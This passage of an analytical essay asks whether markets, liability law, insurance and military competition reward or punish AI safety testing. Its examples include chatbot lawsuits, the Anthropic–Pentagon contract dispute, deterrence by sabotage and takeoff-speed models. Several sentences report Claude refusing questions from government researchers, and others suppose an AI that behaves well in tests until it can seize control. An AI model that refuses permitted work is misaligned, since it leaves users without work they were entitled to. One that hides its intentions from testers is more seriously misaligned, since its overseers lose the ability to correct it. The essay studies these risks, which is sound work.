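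Anthropic does have a legal reason to consider outsiders. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Directors who take this duty seriously will consider some harm to outsiders even when nobody can make the company pay for it. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so a victim of an accident can't rely on it. Thezvi read Anthropic's prospectus as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as a sign that it would not slow down unless its rivals did. But five weeks after filing the prospectus, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next model.

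### Lawsuits over chatbots

Families of chatbot users have brought the best-known cases. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and its business partner Google, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including the claim that the chatbot was a defective product. The companies settled with her and several other families in January 2026 on undisclosed terms.

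The parents of Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They claim ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch before a Google event. If the claim about testing is true, OpenAI cut tests because of a rival, and a successful lawsuit would make it pay for some of the resulting harm. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT. Seven more suits over suicides and delusions followed in November 2025. None of these cases had led to a verdict against OpenAI by early 2026.

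Other claimants have had less success against developers. In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that the chatbot makes mistakes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares. The order did not require payment from any outside firm that had built the chatbot.

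The suits over suicides probably changed products before any judgment. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. Politicians and regulators were also pressing both companies, so the suits were not the only possible cause.

The largest payment by an AI developer was for alleged copyright infringement, not unsafe models. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of using pirated books for training, some of it from its own funds, according to Semafor. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that its lawyers had warned the court of "potentially business-threatening" damages. American copyright law sets a range of damages for each work, so authors don't have to prove how much money they lost. Someone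 harmed by a chatbot usually has to prove both the loss and its cause, which is much harder.

New European rules will make some of that proof easier. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect even if the company took reasonable care. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect, or the defect's link to the harm, if the victim shows that it is likely but the technology's complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, and member states may no longer cap total liability.

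The directive still leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so many hobbyists who modify models are not liable under it. In most countries, a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could protect developers in the cases of hidden misalignment that alignment researchers worry about most.

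### Harms larger than the company

A court can't collect more than a company has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for has too little reason to be careful. Suppose Birch has $10 billion in assets. Even if courts always find it liable, it can pay for at most 20% of a $50 billion accident. Skipping the tests would be unprofitable only if Birch had to pay for at least 30%, so it skips them. Its shareholders lose their investment if the accident happens, but the law doesn't make them pay the remaining $40 billion.

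Now suppose Alder has assets of $50 billion. The same law would make it pay for the whole accident, so testing would clearly be worthwhile. Liability therefore deters rich developers more than poor ones. It could even widen Birch's growth advantage, because Alder has more to lose and so more reason to pay for tests. A person who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model at home may have almost no assets for a court to take.

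The leading developers can pay large damages. Anthropic had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, by thezvi's account, and The New Republic cites estimates that the company is worth $1.5 to $2 trillion. But even $2 trillion would cover only a fifth of the losses from a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the company's shares would be worth far less by the time anyone sued.

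The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, courts would add *punitive damages*, a payment on top of compensation, to reflect the risk of the catastrophe. The developer would then pay in advance for harm that no court could make it pay for afterwards.

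An invented example shows how large the payment might be. A developer with $100 billion deploys a model that has a 5% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. The developer could pay for only 1% of it, so it ignores the other $99 million. To make up for this, a court would have to charge, whenever the smaller accident happened,

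$99 million / 0.05 = $1.98 billion

in punitive damages. The developer now expects to pay the missing $99 million, and has a reason to prevent the catastrophe as well as the accident.

American courts would have trouble awarding this sum. It is about 20 times the harm from the accident, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation are likely to be constitutional. Judges normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. They would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If they put it at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, the payment would fall to about $198 million.

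The proposal also works only if smaller accidents that resemble the catastrophe happen first. Courts would have many chances to penalise the developer of a model that frequently breaks into other companies' computers, but none if the model behaves well until it is able to seize control.

### Insurers

Insurance can make a developer more careless or more careful. If Birch pays the same premium whether or not it tests its models, its insurer bears the cost of accidents, so Birch has even less reason to test. If the premium is higher for untested models, Birch pays more every year it doesn't test, even before an accident happens.

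Insurance can also make more money available to victims than a developer owns, which is why Weil would require developers to carry it. Suppose the law makes Birch buy $10 billion of cover on top of its own $10 billion in assets. Because skipping tests makes its model 2 percentage points more likely to cause an accident, a well-informed insurer charges Birch an extra $200 million a year. Birch also expects to lose an extra $200 million a year from its own assets. The $400 million total is more than the $300 million it saves by not testing, so Birch starts testing.

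Insurers may have better reasons to value safety than the people they insure. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) uses fire insurance as an example. A fireproof house also protects its neighbours, which doesn't profit its owner but does profit an insurer that covers most of the street, because it pays fewer claims. Likewise, if one insurer covered both Birch and the companies its model might damage, Birch's tests could reduce claims from Birch and from those companies.

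The insurance that developers can buy would cover only a small fraction of a $50 billion accident. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.6% of such an accident. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a *captive*, its own insurance company. A captive sets aside the developer's own money for claims, and no outsider has to decide whether the developer's models are safe enough to insure.

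CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also says it could face lawsuits over harm from its models and may be unable to insure itself adequately. The company warned that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe.

Insurers have been excluding AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest applies to injury, property damage and harms such as defamation under a company's general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It rules out claims arising from any use or development of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens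 to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage.

These exclusions mostly affect the businesses that use AI, which now have to bear losses their insurers used to cover. A hospital without cover might ask developers for proof of testing, which would help Alder, or it might equally stop using AI, which would hurt both Alder and Birch. The exclusions apply to tested and untested models alike, so the hospital gets no discount for choosing the safer one.

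Some new policies do make that distinction. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In April 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits. These products mainly protect companies against faulty chatbots and agents, and they are much too small to pay for a catastrophe, but they could grow. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* points out that cyber insurance also began with exclusions from general policies. A separate market developed later.

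But cyber insurers could learn from many thousands of ordinary breaches, whereas nobody has data on AI catastrophes. AI insurers also face the problem that developers keep some of their most capable models from the public. Pocock, writing for the insurance broker Gallagher, raises this problem with Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos, which keeps the model from criminals but also from people whom insurers rely on to assess its risks. An insurer that can't examine either developer's model would have to charge Alder and Birch the same premium, so Birch would keep its $300 million.

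## Whether military competition favours controllable or merely capable AI

States at war worry about losing, and rarely about lawsuits or insurance premiums. An army is at a disadvantage if its drones attack its own troops or react too slowly. Military competition could therefore count for or against step 4 of the argument, depending on how much control over a weapon helps its owner win.

### Control and speed

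Commanders have good reasons to want weapons they can control. An uncontrolled weapon can hit the side that launched it or start an unplanned fight. Rulers also fear losing command of their own forces, since many governments have fallen to military coups. An AI system that could refuse orders, or give its own, would worry a dictator at least as much as an ambitious general does.

But control takes time, and speed can win engagements. A missile flying just above the waves may give a ship's crew about a minute to react, so navies let some defensive guns pick targets and fire automatically.

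Peacetime tests can also make a weapon look more controllable than it is. Suppose an air-defence system mistakes one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for an enemy. In 500 test flights, it would have only about a 5% chance of making this mistake. In a war with 40,000 friendly flights, it would target about four of them. An enemy will also try to fool the system in ways its testers didn't anticipate.

How much risk a state will accept from a new weapon depends on how well it expects to do without it. Suppose an untested weapon has a 25% chance of failing so badly that its owner loses the war. If it works, it raises a weaker state's chance of winning from 30% to 60%, and a stronger state's from 60% to 75%. Allowing for failure, the weaker state's chance rises from 30% to 45% (0.75 × 60%), so it should use the weapon. The stronger state's chance falls from 60% to about 56%, so it does better to wait.

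Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, and Michael Horowitz helped revise it in 2023. Both see pressure towards controllable AI and towards merely capable AI. In *When Speed Kills*, Horowitz (2019) argued that fighting at machine speed could make an army more effective, but that states afraid of losing quickly would have more reason to strike first. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) thought that states were spending too little on military AI for their rivalry to count as an arms race, but he still expected it to make them shorten testing and field unsafe systems. On this view, armies don't want uncontrollable weapons, but may test them too hastily to identify them.

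### Safe for whom

People who call a weapon controllable may mean any of three things:

- **Obedience:** it does what its commander orders, and stops when told to.
- **Reliability:** it works as expected in battle, even against an enemy who tries to fool it.
- **Outside safety:** it doesn't harm people who are neither its owners nor lawful targets, such as civilians and neutral states.

Military competition can favour weapons that obey orders while doing very little to protect civilians. A perfectly obedient and reliable drone can still massacre a village if its commander orders it to. Armies lose battles through disobedience and unreliability, so competition gives them a strong reason to fix both. They usually lose much less by harming outsiders, unless allies desert them or the enemy retaliates.

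An AI system capable of seizing power would endanger its commander along with everyone else if it escaped the commander's control, so an army's interest in keeping the system obedient would also protect outsiders. But this works only if the army notices in time that the system is prone to disobey. A system might obey in every test because it is still too weak to gain anything by disobeying.

### Locks, germs and air defence

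Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of states risking some reliability to gain control. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered the installation of *permissive action links*, locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code, on American nuclear weapons in Europe. The political scientist Peter Feaver described the difficulty of controlling nuclear weapons as an "always/never" dilemma, because they must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. A lock helps prevent unauthorised use, but a lost code or a broken radio could also prevent use that the president has ordered.

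Where control and readiness conflicted, armed forces often preferred readiness. The US Navy did not put code locks on its submarine missiles until the 1990s, because a submarine might lose contact with Washington in a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, which the Air Force denied. Britain armed some of its nuclear bombs with little more than a simple key until 1998. So states will accept some burden for control, but less where control could prevent them from firing. Competition has also done little to test these choices, because no nuclear power has lost a nuclear war by having too many locks or too few.

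Biological weapons are harder to control, since wind can carry them back to the army that released them and some diseases spread from person to person. Britain gave up its offensive programme in the 1950s. President Nixon ended the American one in 1969, when his advisers doubted its military value and the country already had nuclear weapons. These decisions support the idea that armies avoid weapons they can't control.

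The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is evidence against the view that military competition favours controllable weapons. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and the programme continued for more than a decade. This fits a prediction in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that "warning shots" (disasters short of extinction) won't stop a race, because the prize for winning remains. The case shows that a state can keep a dangerous weapon, but the Soviet Union gained no known military advantage from the programme, so it doesn't show that keeping one helps a state win.

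Automated air defence is a closer comparison with AI. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board review in 2005 found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. That arrangement suits a heavy missile attack, but the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The review recommended giving operators more control. The army had a reason to follow this advice, since the mistakes had killed people on its own side, but it learned of the problem only in a war. It also kept the Patriot, because the system could stop missiles.

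Outsiders had less influence after the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. The navy studied the error and went on buying Aegis ships. It later gave the captain a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million, about 6% of what such a cruiser cost. Two accidents can't establish a rule, but the difference between them is what one would expect if militaries mainly correct faults that harm their own forces.

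### What the United States and China require

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions, including against an adversary's countermeasures, and senior officials must review most new kinds twice, before development and before use. The directive is also meant to limit unintended attacks and excessive harm to civilians, so it covers all three kinds of safety.

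The directive makes exceptions where the military needs speed. Automatic systems that defend ships and bases under human supervision don't need the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive it for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. The directive also doesn't cover cyber weapons or AI models that only analyse intelligence, because those models aren't weapons.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts much more weight on speed. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote in it that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Under the strategy, the military should be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, which would leave little time for any gatekeeping the developer hadn't already done. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)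 recounts that Hegseth also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The strategy is the clearest official statement of the competition argument's premises, though it didn't repeal the directive's tests for weapons.

Chinese documents put more emphasis on control. In a position paper submitted to a United Nations meeting in 2021, China asked states to keep weapons under human control. A second paper, from 2022, calls an autonomous weapon unacceptable if it has five features together, including that nobody can stop it once it has started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so states would give up very little by banning it.

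Chinese experts writing for one another have similar worries. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick (2024) reviewed 59 Chinese-language articles on military AI and found widespread concern that the systems were unreliable, easy to deceive and hard to understand. The Communist Party also insists on commanding the army, so obedient AI has political as well as military value. The experts write much less about the safety of outsiders, and foreigners can't see how strictly the army tests what it deploys.

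### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American emphasis on speed and unrestricted use soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, whose model Claude the Pentagon had used since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

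Anthropic had a different reason for each. It thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to fight without human control, given how much harm a mistake could cause. It also thought that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing laws, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

Both limits were contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the model and had no technical means to enforce them. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. However, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said the company's leaders had told him the military would have to call them in real time for an exception. A commander in the middle of a battle would have good reason to object to that.

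On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or he might treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

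Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with it. He signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. The next day Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei, and wrote that they were "very close".

Rivals quickly took the work, with OpenAI announcing its own agreement within hours of the break. On 1 May the War Department, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, named eight companies that would supply AI for its classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The military also kept using Claude for a time. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models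 to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results:

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
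| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. She also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to impose such broad penalties.

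The D.C. Circuit majority saw the case as a contract dispute. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), it held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential term, not because the company wanted more regulation of AI. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the majority's view, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, Claude's training could itself constrain operations, even if Anthropic took no further action on the model.

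One weak example appears in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), which mentions researchers at a government agency whose questions Claude had refused. This seems to be the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Judge Lin also discussed. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the national security version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, in a dissent quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), denied that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the law covers.

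Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Michael said the same day that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war.

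### Safety, or a supplier's limits on use

The Pentagon mostly selected against a supplier's power to set limits on use. Hegseth didn't call Claude unsafe at the February meeting, and the Pentagon didn't object to Anthropic testing its models. It also ran its own tests before deploying them. Alder could spend four months on gatekeeping, accept "all lawful uses" and still win the contract. Thayer defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a vital system.

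The limits still affected safety, but in different ways. The limit on autonomous weapons reflected a judgement about reliability, and the Pentagon has its own reasons to care whether a weapon works. If its tests are good, dropping that limit may change little. The limit on surveillance protected Americans who neither bought nor supplied the AI. Without it, they depend on the law, which Anthropic thought had fallen behind the technology. The dispute therefore fits the expectation that military buyers will value outside safety less than the other two kinds.

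The D.C. Circuit's ruling comes closer to penalising an alignment method. The majority treated training a model to refuse requests as a possible source of danger in war. A developer that wants military contracts now has more reason to leave out this training. It could do so in a separate military model, as Anthropic partly did with Claude Gov, without changing its civilian models.

Whether that would make the military model less aligned depends on whose intentions count, because the developer and the user disagreed in this case. A model that refuses a lawful order may be doing exactly what its developer intended, while a general sees it as disobedient.

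The dispute also affected which models the military uses much more than which companies grow. Spread evenly over two years, the $200 million agreement came to $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors threatened far more. Anthropic estimated possible losses ranging from hundreds of millions of dollars into the billions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California court blocked the ban, so a law did restrain the state from punishing a developer, though it did not restrain the race.

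### Whether states would sabotage a dangerous project

A rival state might restrain an AI project more harshly than any court. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that no state can safely try to dominate the world through AI. Its rivals would lose their independence if it succeeded, and everyone may die if it lost control of its AI. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it finishes, first through spying and cyberattacks and, if those fail, by bombing data centres. The three call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the world.

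If they are right, racing carries a penalty even without a treaty. Suppose a project is worth V to a state if it succeeds, sabotage would cost the state C, and q is the chance of sabotage. Racing pays as long as

(1 − q)V > qC

or q < V / (V + C). With V at 10 and C at 5, sabotage must be more than 67% likely to deter the state. A rival that always attacks the projects it detects, but detects only half of them, would not be enough.

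One of the main objections is that AI progress is hard to detect. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states may miss a breakthrough, or attack over one that never happened. A new algorithm is much harder to spot than a missile silo. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add that nobody has agreed on which step would trigger an attack, and that a state could rebuild its computers or spread them out. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfect information or exact red lines, and that AI companies leak enough for foreign spies to follow their progress. The reply is fair, but in the example above, spies would still have to detect two projects out of three.

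The threat of sabotage would also give projects little reason to use safety methods. A state has as much reason to fear a rival's obedient superintelligence as a disobedient one, and perhaps more, since the obedient one would carry out the rival's plans. Careful testing would not protect a project from attack, and four months of gatekeeping would give saboteurs more time to strike. A state that expected an attack might hide its project and tell fewer people about it, which would make independent safety checks harder. Sabotage could still help if it slowed every leading project while safety research continued.

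## How long selection takes compared with an AI takeoff

Markets and wars take time to change which developers have influence. A takeoff could start before that happens, and whoever led at that moment might control what came next, even if slower competition would have favoured somebody else. The competition argument therefore depends partly on how fast developers who skip safety gain ground compared with how long a takeoff lasts.

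### From a tenth of the field to half

The odds formula, R(t) = R(0) exp(dt), gives the time directly. Suppose developers who skip safety have 10% of the AI business, so their odds are 1 to 9. They have half the business when the odds are even. The odds must therefore grow ninefold, which takes

t = ln 9 / d ≈ 2.2 / d

years, where d is again the difference between the two groups' yearly growth rates.

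| | From 10% to 50% | From 1% to 50% | From 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time if d = 0.05 | 44 years | 92 years | 88 years |
| Time if d = 0.5 | 4.4 years | 9.2 years | 8.8 years |
| d needed to do it in 18 months | 1.46 | 3.06 | 2.93 |

The takeoff in Gan's model lasts eighteen months. A d of 1.46 multiplies the odds by 4.3 every year. At that rate, if the careful developers doubled their business in a year, the others would have to make theirs almost nine times as large.

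Skipping gatekeeping gives a much smaller advantage than this in ordinary business. In the earlier server example, it raised the odds in Birch's favour by about 4% a year. At that rate, developers like Birch would have 10.6% after 18 months, up from 10%, and would need 52 years to reach 50%.

### What the formula leaves out

Years may be the wrong unit, because a takeoff could make everybody grow faster. Suppose gatekeeping cuts a developer's growth rate by a fraction c, however high that rate is. By the time the odds have grown ninefold, the developers who skip it will have multiplied their own business by

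9^(1/c)

If c is a quarter, as in the server example, they need to grow 6,561-fold, which takes nearly 13 doublings. If c is a tenth, they need to grow about 3.5 billion-fold, which takes about 32. At today's speeds that would take a very long time. But economist Robin Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) suggests, based on past jumps in growth such as farming and the Industrial Revolution, that the world economy might begin to double every two weeks within this century. Thirteen doublings would then take six months, and 32 would take little more than a year. So selection could be quick if the whole economy took off, but it would be much slower if AI research sped up while building factories and power stations and signing sales contracts took as long as they do now.

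A fixed delay also leaves a developer further behind when growth is faster. Suppose Alder follows the same path as Birch, four months later. Birch's systems will always have 26% more output than Alder's if output doubles every year, and 16 times as much if it doubles every month. And if a system becomes far more useful on crossing some threshold, such as being able to do AI research without people, Birch will have that advantage for four months before Alder does.

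The formula also leaves out companies that stop testing their AI because they are copying competitors or because they expect competitors to stop. Either response can raise untested AI's share of the business from 10% to 100% without changing any company's growth rate.

Finally, one side can win before market shares have changed much. A developer with 10% of the market might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and would then not need to win over the remaining customers one by one.

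### Three ways the future could be decided

Kokotajlo used three scenarios to show how performance, cost and date can each decide who controls the future. He meant them as illustrations and didn't claim they were the most likely outcomes.

In the scenario Kokotajlo calls "FOOM", a single AI system, or one lab's family of systems, reaches a level from which it improves very rapidly and becomes much cheaper to run. This gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, so the outcome depends mostly on which project gets there first. Kokotajlo imagines two projects, and the one building a system twice as capable and half the price loses because it needs 100 days longer. Gatekeeping takes about 120 days, so a developer using it would lose in the same way unless it started with a long enough lead.

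A method that performs worse or costs more than others, such as scaling up systems that imitate humans, can still do well in this scenario, because the system only needs to be good enough to start the takeoff. If it is expensive, the first project able to build it could probably raise the money, perhaps by being nationalised.

"Gradual Economic Takeover" is nearly the opposite. The world economy speeds up over several decades as billions of AI agents take over more of the work, and nobody holds most of the power. AI designs become popular by combining good performance with low cost, and the values of the most popular ones shape the future. Being a few months late hardly matters, so developers can take the time to get a difficult method right. But a permanent cost adds up over decades. With the 4% a year from the server example, developers who skip gatekeeping would go from 10% of the business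 to 28% in thirty years, which is a large change but well short of a takeover.

In "Final Conflict", the economy develops in the same gradual way, but several powerful factions spend almost a decade scheming against each other through propaganda, alliances and cold warfare. Clever strategy matters more than wealth, so each faction needs the most capable AI advisers it can get and can afford to pay a lot for them. Alignment methods therefore compete on performance. Gatekeeping would do well, since the tested system performs as well as the untested one. A method that kept AI from having large effects on the world would do badly, because a world leader wants advice that has large effects. Kokotajlo thinks the same method could be perfectly competitive in the gradual scenario.

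### Whether a middle range escapes both dangers

In a fast takeoff, selection has little time to act, but a developer that delays may lose everything. Delay is less dangerous in a slow takeoff, but even a modest disadvantage from alignment has time to matter. Kokotajlo noticed this dilemma while asking whether aligned AI could ever compete with unaligned AI, since at least one unaligned system would be willing to cut ethical corners. He tentatively hoped for something in between, a "moderate date competition".

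How wide that middle range is depends on the method. Suppose, as an arbitrary rule, that a developer can survive a delay of D if it takes up no more than a fifth of the takeoff. Suppose also that selection is slow enough if developers who skip the method can't get from 10% to half before the takeoff ends. Then a takeoff of length T avoids both dangers when

5D < T < ln 9 / d

For gatekeeping, D is four months, so the takeoff has to last more than 20 months. The upper limit depends on how much faster the developers who skip it grow:

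| Growth advantage from skipping gatekeeping | Takeoffs that avoid both dangers |
|---|---|
| 0.043 a year (the server example) | 20 months to 52 years |
| 0.5 a year | 20 months to 4.4 years |
| 1.46 a year | None |

So the middle range is wide unless the method is both slow and very damaging to growth. By the same rule, a six-week delay, like Anthropic's at the end of 2026, would fit into a takeoff as short as seven months.

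That is encouraging, but it counts the delay only once. If each of five successive models had to wait four months for testing, the delays would use up the whole 20 months. Gatekeeping would then need a takeoff of more than eight years to stay within the one-fifth rule. The range also disappears if two developers start level and the first to finish takes everything, because even a week's delay is too long. Developers who cut safety because they expect to lose remain a problem at any takeoff speed.

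### Current estimates of a takeoff's length

Forecasts of how long an AI takeoff would last range from months to many years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the path from an "automated coder", which could replace a leading project's entire coding staff, to a superintelligence much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. With the settings preferred by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance that this takes less than a year and a 43% chance that it takes less than three. Lifland's own figures are 30% and 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that superintelligence takes longer than three years or never follows. His figures are higher partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

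Much of the uncertainty is about *research taste*, the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments. Better taste speeds up research, which produces AI with still better taste, but new ideas get harder to find. In the median case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. In its previous model, the group assumed that each would take about 30% less time.

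This difference greatly changes the total time. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take 19 months. If the ratio is 1.2 instead, they take 13 years. The full model also includes growth in computing power, which would shorten both times.

Kokotajlo, who by then belonged to the group, called this the best existing model of the process, but he trusted its estimates of when a takeoff would begin more than its estimates of how fast it would be. In the model, an early takeoff tends to be fast. He was not sure this was right, because the vast computing power accumulated by then could also speed up a late takeoff. If so, a delay during a late takeoff would be no less harmful than a delay during an early one.

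Gan's figure of 18 months comes from the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, and the group stresses that it is highly uncertain. The 18 months would begin with the automated coder and end with AI that dominates top human experts, which is short of superintelligence. Members' median dates for the automated coder range from 2027 to 2030. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely, since it would have fewer new American models and methods to copy. A developer that delayed once, by four months, might therefore lose the date competition to another American developer but not to a Chinese one.

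### Evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration

The shortest forecasts require AI progress to speed up by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that continues even if human staff, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Automating all AI research would not guarantee it, because the automated researchers could run out of easy ideas.

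Their basic test uses three percentages. Let p be the change in the pace of discovery when algorithms become 1% more efficient and the AI doing research stays the same. Let q be the change in that pace when this AI becomes 1% more capable, and r the change in AI capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Progress then accelerates by itself if

p + q × r > 1

In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, p is well below 1, so growth has depended on a growing number of researchers. AI adds the second term, because better algorithms make better AI, which helps find the next ones.

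Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the condition holds if one more point on Epoch AI's capabilities index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, so the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs, though it would still speed up research. In simplified terms, each improvement leads to another one 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, which adds up to 2.5 times the original. At full strength, each improvement would lead to another of the same size, and the total would grow without limit.

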